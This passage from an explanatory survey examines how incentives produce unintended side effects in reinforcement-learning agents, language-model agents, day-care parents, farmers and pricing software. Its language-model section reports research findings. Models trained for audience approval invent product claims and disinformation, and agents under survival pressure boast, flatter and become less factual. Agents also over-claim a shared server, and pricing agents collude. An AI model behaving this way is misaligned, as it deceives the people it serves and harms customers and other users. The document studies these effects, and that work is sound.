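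where $\eta_i$ is the settings of giver $i$'s incentive function, $\hat{\theta}_j$ is the settings of recipient $j$'s policy after its update, and $J_i$ is the giver's ordinary reward. The first factor is how the payments changed what the recipient learned. The second is how that change affected the giver. To calculate the first factor, the giver has to know how the recipient learns, or estimate it by watching. Yang and colleagues tested a version that estimates, and it also solved the game, though more slowly.

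In the Escape Room, groups of these agents got close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three (two of which have to pull the lever). In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more apples than agents with Hughes and colleagues' inequality penalties.

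Yang and colleagues regularly tested a harvester's incentive function on two scripted partners, one that cleaned the river and one that fired its cleaning beam but missed. For a while, the harvester gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding misses. They suggest that its real partner had stopped missing by then, so the harvester no longer had practice telling the two apart. A new partner could have earned rewards by firing the beam without cleaning anything, and the harvester's training results would not have revealed the problem.

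The method also works well for exploiting others. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the payments led the ordinary learner to cooperate while the paying agent defected. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 if both had cooperated. Yang and colleagues note that recipients in their model can't refuse a payment, and they leave open how to stop agents from misusing the ability to pay others.

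### What happens if agents can refuse?

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, measures how much an agent loses by going along with such payments. An agent's exploitation is

$$e = \max(0,\; G_{\text{alone}} - G_{\text{paid}})$$

where $G_{\text{paid}}$ is its total reward including payments, and $G_{\text{alone}}$ is what it would have earned if all agents had learned independently and never paid each other.

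The original Escape Room is poorly suited to detecting exploitation. Independent learners go to the closed door and end up with −1, the same as an unpaid agent at the lever, so the formula for exploitation gives zero. After Chelărescu lowered the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1, independent learners learned to stay put and earn 0. With Yang and colleagues' method, one agent collected the reward at the door while the other kept going to the lever, even after the payments had stopped.

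An agent trained only to maximize reward should eventually learn that staying put is better than going to the lever unrewarded. It probably kept going because agents explore less as training goes on, so a settled policy can outlast the rewards that produced it. Once this happens, the giver has good reason to stop giving rewards, because they count against it and the other agent goes to the lever anyway.

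Chelărescu then let agents reject all incoming payments as part of an action. This reduced exploitation, but it also ended cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start with a reward of 0. The design probably contributed a lot to this result. The door gave a reward of 1.1 and the lever cost 1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 would leave neither agent worse off, and the giver lost the money even when the recipient rejected it. Rejection can help a worker only while payments are still shaping what it learns, because once the payments stop there is nothing left to reject.

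In Cleanup, the harvester lost out because it gave the cleaner far more reward than it gained from the apples. The agents swapped roles from time to time, but at one point the cleaner was earning about 100 and the harvester about −60, while independent learners earned about 5 each. The pair's total had risen from 10 to 40, so a designer who looked only at social welfare would have called this a success. When the harvester tried to give less, the cleaner stopped cooperating. Letting the cleaner refuse rewards would not help the harvester.

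### Making the selfish choice the cooperative one

A central body that rewards the agents collects no apples itself, so it has no reason to exploit anyone. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) proposes a way for such a body to set these rewards without knowing how the agents learn.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the aim is to pay enough that R is greater than T and S is greater than P, so that cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The reward of 1.5 that failed when the temptation rose to 3 met only the second condition. In longer games, such as Cleanup, a single action can affect rewards many steps later, so IQ-Flow replaces the four payoffs with estimates of long-run reward. It tries to set payments so that

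$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{\text{self}}(s,a) = \arg\max_{a} Q_{\text{group}}(s,a)$$

Here $Q_{\text{self}}$ is the reward, including payments, that an agent can expect after action $a$ in state $s$, given what the others do, and $Q_{\text{group}}$ is the total reward that all agents can expect from the environment. The condition means that the agent's best action is also best for the group.

IQ-Flow learns both estimates from a record of past play. Where they favour different actions, it calculates how a change in payments would alter $Q_{\text{self}}$ and adjusts the payments until $Q_{\text{self}}$ is highest for the cooperative action. It also estimates what a selfish agent would do without payments, and an optional cost term discourages paying where that action is already the cooperative one.

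The method needs no access to the agents' policies or learning rules, but the central body must observe every agent's actions and rewards and be able to add to each agent's reward directly. The record must contain enough examples of cooperation to estimate its value, and the agents must learn well enough to find the action that now earns the most reward. The method also sets no budget for the added rewards.

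IQ-Flow also assumes that the recorded rewards include everything the designer cares about. If the renovation example recorded only a reward for speed, working fast would be best for both the contractor and the "group". IQ-Flow would then have no conflict to correct, and the result would still be worth 0.

Guresti and colleagues tested IQ-Flow in three repeated two-player games, the Escape Room with five and ten agents, and two-player Cleanup on a small map. In the five-agent Escape Room, it reached the best possible total of 28, faster than an earlier central method from Yang and colleagues. With ten agents, IQ-Flow reached the maximum of 45 while the earlier method did poorly, although Yang and colleagues had reported 45 with their method, a result Guresti and colleagues couldn't reproduce. In Cleanup, the earlier method rewarded the harvester for collecting apples, which it would have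 done anyway, while IQ-Flow learned not to give that reward. Guresti and colleagues left taxes for later work because a tax changes rewards only indirectly.

The Cleanup results became erratic late in training. Guresti and colleagues explain that the agents' policies drifted too far from the payment scheme, and they got stable results by resetting the agents' learning every 1,000 episodes. New agents learned faster with a trained and frozen payment scheme than agents that shared all their rewards. Freezing may be more practical than resetting, because nobody can reset the learning of people or of another company's software, and a central body is least likely to know the learning rules of these agents.

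## What happens when language-model agents compete for reward or survival?

The taxpayers and harvesters in the earlier simulations learned from the rewards they received. With a language-model agent, researchers can either use a reward to retrain the model (a trained incentive) or only mention it in the prompt (a described incentive). A trained incentive changes the model, so its effect persists when the prompt changes, while a described incentive normally affects the agent only while the description is in the prompt.

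A third possible cause of the agent's behaviour is the human writing it was trained on, which includes advertisements, election speeches and stories about people fighting to survive. A model that boasts when told it is in a contest may be responding to the prize, or it may be imitating the way people write in contests.

### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of an incentive applied through training on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in every case.

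Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the 20 characters in the audience (one example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source, the audience votes, and training makes the winning message more likely. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character thought. It minimises

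$$-\log \pi(m_y \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

where $a$ is the source, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, $m_y$ is the winner, $t_i$ is what character $i$ thought, and π is the probability that the model assigns to a text. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

Neither term rewards accuracy. The characters see the messages but not the source, so they can't penalise made-up claims. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description doesn't mention silicone. This is much like paying the renovation contractor for speed alone, because persuasiveness is measured and accuracy isn't.

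The experiment involves little competition, because both messages in a training vote come from the same model and no rival adapts to what the model learns. It tests selection by an audience, which is one part of competition.

### How large were the side effects?

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

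The two numbers in each pair are on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, so "6.3%" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the choices. Total sales didn't grow, because every character always bought one of the two products. The harms are relative increases, mostly from small bases.

The first two pairs also combine results from different runs. The 6.3% comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from Llama with text feedback. The 4.9% comes from Llama and the 22.3% from Qwen. Only the social media pair describes a single trained model. These are the results with each gain matched to its own harm:

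| Task and harm | Model and training | Choices won | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
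| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 sources, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches, and the 188.6% rise in disinformation amounts to about 32 more posts.

GPT-4o assessed harm by answering a yes-or-no question about each message. For misrepresentation, it judged whether the pitch would probably count as unfair or deceptive conduct, in terms taken from US consumer law. For disinformation, it checked whether the message contained any figure that was not in the source. This second test catches a post that reports 80 deaths when the figure in the article was "at least 78", but it would miss a false claim with no number in it and would flag a correct figure that the agent had learned elsewhere.

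El and Zou compared these answers with human judgements on 20 examples per question. For four of the five questions, the answers matched the human judgements on 18 of the 20 examples. That is decent agreement, but 20 examples are too few to rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%, which is about as large as some of the rates in the table.

They also asked GPT-4o each question three times, and the sales result looks unreliable across those repeats. Llama's misrepresentation rate was 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% before training, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after text feedback. Two of the three checks showed no change, so nearly all of the 14.0% increase comes from one low reading before training. The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable, since all three readings were below 1.8% before training and above 4.6% after it.

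Changing the audience weakened some of the effects. El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

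Llama's social media posts are an exception even with the original audience, because they became more popular but contained invented figures less often. Qwen's rate of invented figures started well below Llama's and rose while Llama's fell, and the two finished fairly close together. Perhaps training pulls both models towards a style that this audience likes, with more unsupported figures than Qwen first used and fewer than Llama did.

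A test with people supports the finding that training made the model more persuasive. In 925 choices between pitches from a trained and an untrained model, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to what the simulated audience had predicted. The test covered only sales and didn't measure whether anyone was misled.

The most helpful comparison would be with a model trained on randomly chosen messages. Fine-tuning on any messages might make a model a little less faithful to its source, and if we compare a trained model with an untrained one, we attribute all of that effect to the audience.

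### One sentence in the prompt

A described incentive can change behaviour a great deal with no training. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five language models in a simulated economy where generating text costs energy. A call to a model costs

$$C = 0.015\,T\sqrt{S}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) it generates and $S$ is its size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units and a model of size 9 about 45. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

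Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units of energy for correctly answering a multiple-choice question, depending on its difficulty. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. In each of 30 rounds, the agents recommend actions to each other, then each decides separately whether to attempt a question, donate or stay idle.

Hansen and colleagues ran this default set-up, which they call the baseline, with two versions of the prompt. The competitive version told each agent to maximise its own energy, and the cooperative version told it to maximise the total energy of all agents. The rules and the sets of questions were the same. These are averages over five runs:

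| Model | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Actions spent donating, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

Agents with the competitive prompt never donated. With the cooperative prompt they donated often, almost always to the two largest models, which kept running out. Some donors shut down as a result, Gemma in two of the five cooperative runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one. Neither shut down in the competitive runs.

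The group gained little from the sacrifice. Adding up the rounds in the table gives 112 active agent-rounds out of a possible 150 with the cooperative prompt, and 109 with the competitive one. Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so spending a donation of 100 on more questions would bring back about 36. Multiplying the published averages suggests that the agents earned roughly a fifth less from questions when they were trying to maximise the group's energy. This estimate is crude, but the direction is plausible because agents can't answer a question on a turn when they donate.

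The side effect depended on the environment as well as the prompt. When Hansen and colleagues made tokens cost the same for every model, which also made them cheaper, no model shut down or donated, even with the cooperative prompt. A designer who tested that prompt only in this version would have seen no donations.

Talking also used a lot of energy. Without the round of recommendations, agents in the cooperative runs coordinated much worse, choosing the same question about 21 times per run instead of 9. But they saved the energy they would have used on recommending, and Qwen3.5-9B stayed active for 23.6 rounds instead of 10.4.

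Each setting had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the smaller effects could easily be noise. The increase in donations from none to dozens is harder to dismiss.

### Why was sabotage so rare?

In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make one question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total and only with the competitive prompt.

The payoffs explain this well enough without assuming that the agents have good character. Sabotage uses up a turn that the agent could have spent on a question worth up to 800 units. The competitive prompt also told agents to maximise their own energy, not to finish ahead of the others, so even a ruthless agent would gain almost nothing from a rival's loss and should rarely sabotage one.

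Agents did behave in subtly self-serving ways when they had less to lose by it. With the competitive prompt, they more often recommended the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves, and they sometimes asked rivals for donations. Steering several agents to the same question usually wastes their effort, but it isn't always hostile, since two agents might both be well suited to it.

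### When only one agent can win

A better test of hostility is a contest in which one agent can succeed only if the others fail. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) set one up with four leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In each round, every agent read all the earlier proposals and then proposed its own answer to the same task. In the survival version, the prompt described the debate as zero-sum, with only one possible winner and the loser removed from the platform. The instructions were still to put completing the task first.

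Performance fell on all three tasks. Ma and colleagues scored the first, hard search questions with known answers, by accuracy. The other two were open-ended research questions and persuasive essays. For these, a language model checked each factual claim against search results and rated it 0, 0.5 or 1. The factuality score is the average of these ratings.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Survival debate | Survival debate with a fair judge |
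|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions (accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, but factuality fell by about half or more. Ma and colleagues also had a language model score the debates for exaggerated self-praise, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. The combined score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on the search questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on the essays. They suggest that a task without a correct answer allows more of this behaviour, which seems right, since boasting can't make a wrong answer match the correct one.

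The fair judge, another agent that commented on the quality of each proposal after every round, reduced the boasting and improved factuality, but it also halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues think the judge made the agents converge too soon and discouraged the guesses that hard searches need. A biased judge, which praised certain agents whatever they wrote, produced much more flattery.

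The survival prompt combines several pressures, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the answers worse. Agents might write worse answers because they fear removal (or act as though they do), because only one can win, or because they are trying to please the evaluator that picks the winner. A debate with one winner and no removal would separate the effect of the removal threat from the other two.

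### Changing the instructions but not the payoffs

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better description would prevent this kind of trouble among five agents that share a server.

The server can supply 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent asks for between 2 and 8 units, without knowing what the others will ask for, and does its task better the more it receives. If the requests add up to 20 or less, everyone gets what they asked for. If the total $X$ is above 20, each agent loses a share

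$$1 - \left(\frac{20}{X}\right)^2$$

of its request. If all five ask for 8, the total is 40 and each loses 75%, which leaves it with 2. The server then delivers 10 units altogether, half of what it could have supplied if each agent had asked for 4.

Asking for less is still a bad strategy for an agent that seeks only to maximise its own computing power. If the other four ask for 4 each, an agent that also asks for 4 gets 4, while one that asks for 8 gets 8 × (20/24)², or about 5.6, and the others drop to 2.8 each. If the other four ask for 8 each, asking for 8 gets the agent 2, and asking for 4 gets it only 1.2. An agent's allocation grows with its request as long as it asks for less than the other four combined. Those four must ask for at least 8 in total, and no agent can ask for more than 8, so asking for the maximum is always the best reply. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the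 one in which every agent asks for 8.

Huang and colleagues kept the server's rule fixed and changed how the prompt ranked the agents' two goals. One version put the agent's own task first and avoiding overload second, another reversed the order, and a third left the goals unranked. The second and third versions led to less waste than the first, but neither ended the overload, even though agents received a report after each round on what they had got and how much they had lost. Some agents kept making large requests, which Huang and colleagues interpret as relying on others to cut back.

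The payoffs suggest two reasons why the instructions fell short. First, an agent that gives its own task any weight can still gain by asking for more, because changing the prompt left the rule unchanged. Second, an agent that wants to avoid overload can't do so alone. If one of the five requests 8, the other four have to average 3 or less, and each has to guess this before seeing the requests.

Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need coordination mechanisms or hard limits. A cap of 4 units per agent would prevent overload regardless of the prompt. But as a side effect, it would waste capacity whenever one agent needed 8 units and the others needed very little.

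### Was it the training, the description or the human text?

El and Zou's experiment is the only one here that isolates the effect of training. They used the same prompts before and after training, so the wording of the incentive can't account for the change. But rejection fine-tuning can only reinforce messages that the model already writes. Qwen misrepresented about 1% of products before any audience had voted, presumably because its training data included a lot of advertising, and the reward made this existing behaviour more common. The audience's preferences also came from a language model.

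The two prompts in The Energy Society isolate the effect of the description, because only the stated goal changed while the models, costs and questions stayed the same. The shared-server experiment does this too, on a smaller scale. Neither experiment retrained the models, although agents in The Energy Society could learn a little from experience because their prompts included a record of their last ten rounds. When Hansen and colleagues removed all information about past rounds, the share of attempts that went to the hardest questions rose from 38% to 57% in the competitive setting. Ma and colleagues' debates also involve only a description, but that description changed several things at once.

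None of the four experiments isolates behaviour learned from human text. Gemma may have revived its failing partners because it misjudged what they could earn, or because characters in stories rescue their teammates. An experiment could test this by keeping the payoffs the same and changing the story, so that an agent with no energy "receives no further prompts" instead of shutting down. If the donations stopped, the story caused them. In the first section, Claude agents conserved a stock that could not run out, which suggests that stories matter but doesn't show whether the response to them comes from human text or later training. Separating the two would probably require models trained on different human text.

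Comparing existing models doesn't settle the cause either. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, one agent picks items from warehouse shelves and a faster one packs them. Each completed job earns 10 points and an idle agent loses 0.1 points a second, so the packer loses points while it waits. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the packer, took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs. GPT-4o mini never did, and in one run its score fell to −18.8 while it waited. Both models were given the same description of the reward, but they differ in the human text they were trained on, their later training and their general ability, any of which could explain the result.

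Asking the models why they competed too hard is no more reliable. After the survival debates, Ma and colleagues put this question to each agent in two questionnaires, one saying it had won and the other saying it had lost. The agent's behaviour in the debate was the same in both cases, but when told it had won, o3 blamed itself 61% of the time and the rules 7%. When told it had lost, it blamed itself 14% of the time and the rules 86%.

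The cause determines what a designer can fix. Hansen and colleagues could stop the donations by changing one sentence. A company that had trained a model on customers' choices couldn't undo the training that way, because El and Zou's sales prompt never mentioned a competitor and already included an instruction to stay true to the product description.

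## Do these side effects appear among people and in deployed systems?

The effect of an incentive can outlast the incentive among people too. The best-known example is a fine in Haifa, Israel, for parents who collected their children late from day care.

### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 16:00, and the contract didn't say what would happen if a parent came later. In practice, a teacher waited with the child. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten minutes late or more. They cancelled it at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had a fine. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

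| | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | Next eight weeks | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Most pick-ups were still on time. A centre with 34 children has about 170 pick-ups a week, so the late share rose from roughly 5% to 11%.

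Ten centres is a small sample, but the pattern is hard to put down to luck. Lateness rose more in every centre with a fine than in any centre without one. If the fine had made no difference, a random choice of six centres would produce that split once in 210 tries. (Gneezy and Rustichini left out two further centres because their records were incomplete.)

Gneezy and Rustichini's title refers to one explanation for why the fine made parents later, which is that they had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a patient teacher, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. The fine was also low. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so 10 shekels would have paid for 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting, and parents rarely came after 16:30.

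Fear of expulsion, rather than guilt, could also explain the parents' behaviour. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually expel the child. The fine suggested to parents that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and cancelling it didn't bring the worry back. This explains the last column of the table fairly well. To explain the same column with guilt, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

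Gneezy and Rustichini also consider a third explanation, that the fine may have pushed the centres into a state where several parents were late and the others had less reason to hurry. One late parent already keeps a teacher at work, so a second adds almost nothing to her inconvenience. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data whether the account based on information or the one based on norms is right. The study doesn't prove that money destroys moral motives, though people often cite it as proof.

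### Did anyone get the same result again?

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks quoted in 2005 on Econlib, an economics website, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a repeat of the experiment at ten centres with the same fine. The managers of these centres agreed that Rubinstein could call them. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended.

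The repeat also tracked individual families and found that those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This fits the information account slightly better, since these families had the most reason to wonder how much the centre would tolerate. But the repeat was by the same two researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation, and its report is unpublished and a few pages long.

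Other evidence points the opposite way. In online surveys about a day-care fine, people said they would be late less often if fined, and they went back to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. These answers may not match what people would actually do, since leaving work on time is harder than saying you would.

A real fine also reduced late pick-ups in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 municipal centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the fine was introduced. They note that, unlike in Haifa, the town consulted parents beforehand, explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, and set a fine that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. As a last resort, the town could also exclude the child.

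The possibility of exclusion matters for the information account, because parents in Asnières had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen. But the town introduced all the features at once and had no comparison group, so we can't tell which one reduced lateness, or even whether the fine caused all of the drop. Lateness was also already much rarer there, at about 0.6% of pick-ups.

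### When a payment weakens another motive

Economists call the guilt explanation crowding out. An incentive changes what people gain or lose from an act, and it may also change how much they care about the act for other reasons. Crowding out occurs when the second effect works against the first.

Suppose a volunteer gives five hours a week unpaid. Each dollar of hourly pay would add one hour, but being paid at all removes three hours she gave out of goodwill. At $1 an hour she gives 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 hours, at $3 she is back to 5, and only higher pay increases her hours above that. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this categorical crowding out, because it depends on whether there is an incentive and not on its size. If each dollar instead removed half an hour of goodwill, this would be marginal crowding out, and pay would still increase her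 hours, but only half as fast as the designer expected.

Gneezy and Rustichini describe a related experiment in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

In a survey of 50 experiments, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find evidence that crowding out can happen in several ways. An incentive can reveal what the person who set it thinks of you. It can suggest that this is a business matter, where looking after yourself is acceptable. It can also make people feel controlled, or take the pleasure out of something they already enjoyed. Children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but after they received a toy for helping, their rate of helping fell by 40%.

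Some effects outlast the incentive, as in Haifa. Swiss students who had played a public-goods game (in which players contribute to a shared pot) with rewards and penalties contributed 26% less after these were removed than students who had never played with them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes take this as a sign that incentives can change what people learn to want, though they warn that experiments lasting a few hours provide little evidence about lasting changes in motives.

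### When a penalty strengthens cooperation

An incentive sometimes strengthens people's other motives for the same behaviour. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this crowding in and say it appears less common than the opposite effect, crowding out. It seems to occur more often in games with more than three players, which is encouraging for public policy.

The effect of a penalty depends on who imposes it. Mild penalties set by the experimenter had little effect on contributions among 102 Swiss students, but the same kind of penalty worked much better when the students had voted for it. People learn from a vote that their peers disapprove of free-riding. A fine can also draw attention to a rule. In one experiment, a stated obligation to contribute had more effect when a weak monetary incentive accompanied it. A stronger incentive added nothing further and had no effect without the stated obligation.

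Penalties can reassure people too. In a Japanese experiment, participants cooperated more when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though they could not be punished themselves. Their own payoffs for contributing were unchanged, so they apparently wanted to cooperate but didn't want to be taken advantage of.

These cases help explain the French result, since Asnières involved parents in designing the fine and explained whom lateness hurt. But they don't provide a reliable method for designing incentives, because Bowles and Polanía-Reyes sorted the experiments by mechanism after seeing the results, and many experiments fit more than one mechanism.

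### Punishing people who contribute

The simulated punishers in the welfare models punished only defectors. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public-goods game with 1,120 students in 16 participant pools around the world and found that some participants also punished cooperators.

In each round, each member of a four-player group received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor 0.6 but gave the group 1.6. Each player ended up with 20 tokens if everyone kept all their tokens, and 32 if everyone contributed them all. In one version of the game, players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the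 target 3.

Many players punished free-riders, but some also punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had themselves. Punishment of these contributors was rare in Boston and Nottingham and common in Athens and Muscat. When players could punish each other, average contributions were 18.0 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens.

As in the welfare models, higher contributions don't always lead to higher payoffs. If punishment raises the average contribution by 5 tokens, each member gains 0.6 × 5 = 3 tokens. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, so an average of 0.75 points per member per round cancels the gain. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that average payoffs were lower with punishment than without it in many of the countries.

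Revenge is one likely reason people punish those who contribute, since a free-rider who has been punished may suspect that the high contributors were responsible. Other experiments in the survey found that high contributors who were punished contributed less in later rounds, perhaps because they felt hostility instead of shame.

Punishing cooperators was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. This is a correlation across 16 groups of students, from cities that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that better courts would stop people from punishing cooperators. Still, the results show that a designer can't assume punishment will fall on its intended targets, even when the rules and payoffs are identical.

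### Paying farmers to conserve

Conservation payments face Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem when protecting wildlife takes land or labour away from crops. *Financial incentives often fail to reconcile agricultural productivity and pro-conservation behavior* (Bell, Rakotonarivo and colleagues, 2023) tested such payments in games that hundreds of farmers in Europe, Africa and Asia played on linked tablets.

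In these games, what one player did changed the landscape for the others in later rounds. In a game about pests, played in Vietnam and Cambodia, farmers could spray pesticide or rely on insects such as wasps, which also eat pests on neighbouring farms. In a second game, farmers could scare animals away, kill them, or set aside habitat. The animals were geese in Orkney, elephants in Gabon and lions in Tanzania. Scaring an elephant off one field tends to send it to a neighbour's, while habitat helps everyone nearby. A third game, played in Kenya and Madagascar, was about forest or fallow land that benefits the farms around it.

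Bell and colleagues designed the games so that conservation could also benefit the farmers. They hoped payments would help players find ways to get both more wildlife and better harvests. The payments could encourage conservation, but they did not improve wildlife and harvests together.

The measure of joint success was production multiplied by conservation. If a payment raises conservation by 25% and lowers production by 20%, the product does not change (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). The same payment would look like a clear success if only habitat were counted and a failure if only crops were.

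Groups with more education, more women and a better gender balance did better on the joint measure. Bell and colleagues did not assign these characteristics, so groups that had them may also have differed in other ways. The researchers suggest that designers tie payments to both outcomes or offer insurance against wildlife damage.

A payment can also advance one environmental aim while setting back another. Fleming, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of price shocks and payments on crop diversification and forest use*, ran a game with vanilla farmers in Madagascar. Payments led players to conserve more forest but reduced the variety of land uses on the farms. A fall in the vanilla price, by contrast, encouraged farmers to grow more kinds of crops.

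### Pricing software that learns to charge more

Companies increasingly let software set their prices. When two sellers compete, each one's program is part of the other's environment. If both sellers reward their programs only for profit, the side effect may fall on customers.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated price competition between two Q-learning programs. In each round, both programs chose one of 15 prices, customers bought more from the cheaper seller, and each program was rewarded with its own profit. The programs remembered the previous round's prices and had no other way to communicate.

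In the main version, each unit costs a seller 1. If both sellers play the Nash equilibrium of a single round, they charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. If they acted as a monopoly they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. The researchers measured how far profits had moved from the first figure to the second:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^{N}$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^{M}$ is the monopoly profit. The programs typically ended with Δ between 70% and 90%. At 80%, each earns about 0.315.

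High prices are unstable if each seller considers only the current round. When both charge 1.92, a seller that drops to about 1.66 earns 0.41 in that round, a gain of 0.07. When Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, because in a single later round at the competitive profit, the undercutter earns 0.11 less than it would have at high prices, which is more than the 0.07 it gained.

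Each program learned to retaliate from rewards for its own profit, without anyone programming it to do so. A company that wanted more profit got it at its customers' expense.

The simulation has important limits. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which is over a year even if prices change every minute. Demand stayed the same throughout, and both sellers used the same simple learning method. Companies might train their software on past data or in simulations first, but the software would then compete with rivals it had not trained against.

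Later work makes slow learning less reassuring. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that innocent-looking phrases in their prompts affected how high prices went. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves that if one seller adopts a standard learning algorithm and the other then works out its most profitable response, prices can end up near monopoly levels without either seller's program threatening the other. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss these cases.

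### German petrol stations

There is much less evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first released in 2020, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records but did not know which stations used the software, so they treated a station as an adopter if it suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals.

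Stations that adopt the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a station might buy it because its local market is improving. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since headquarters is less likely to be responding to one local market.

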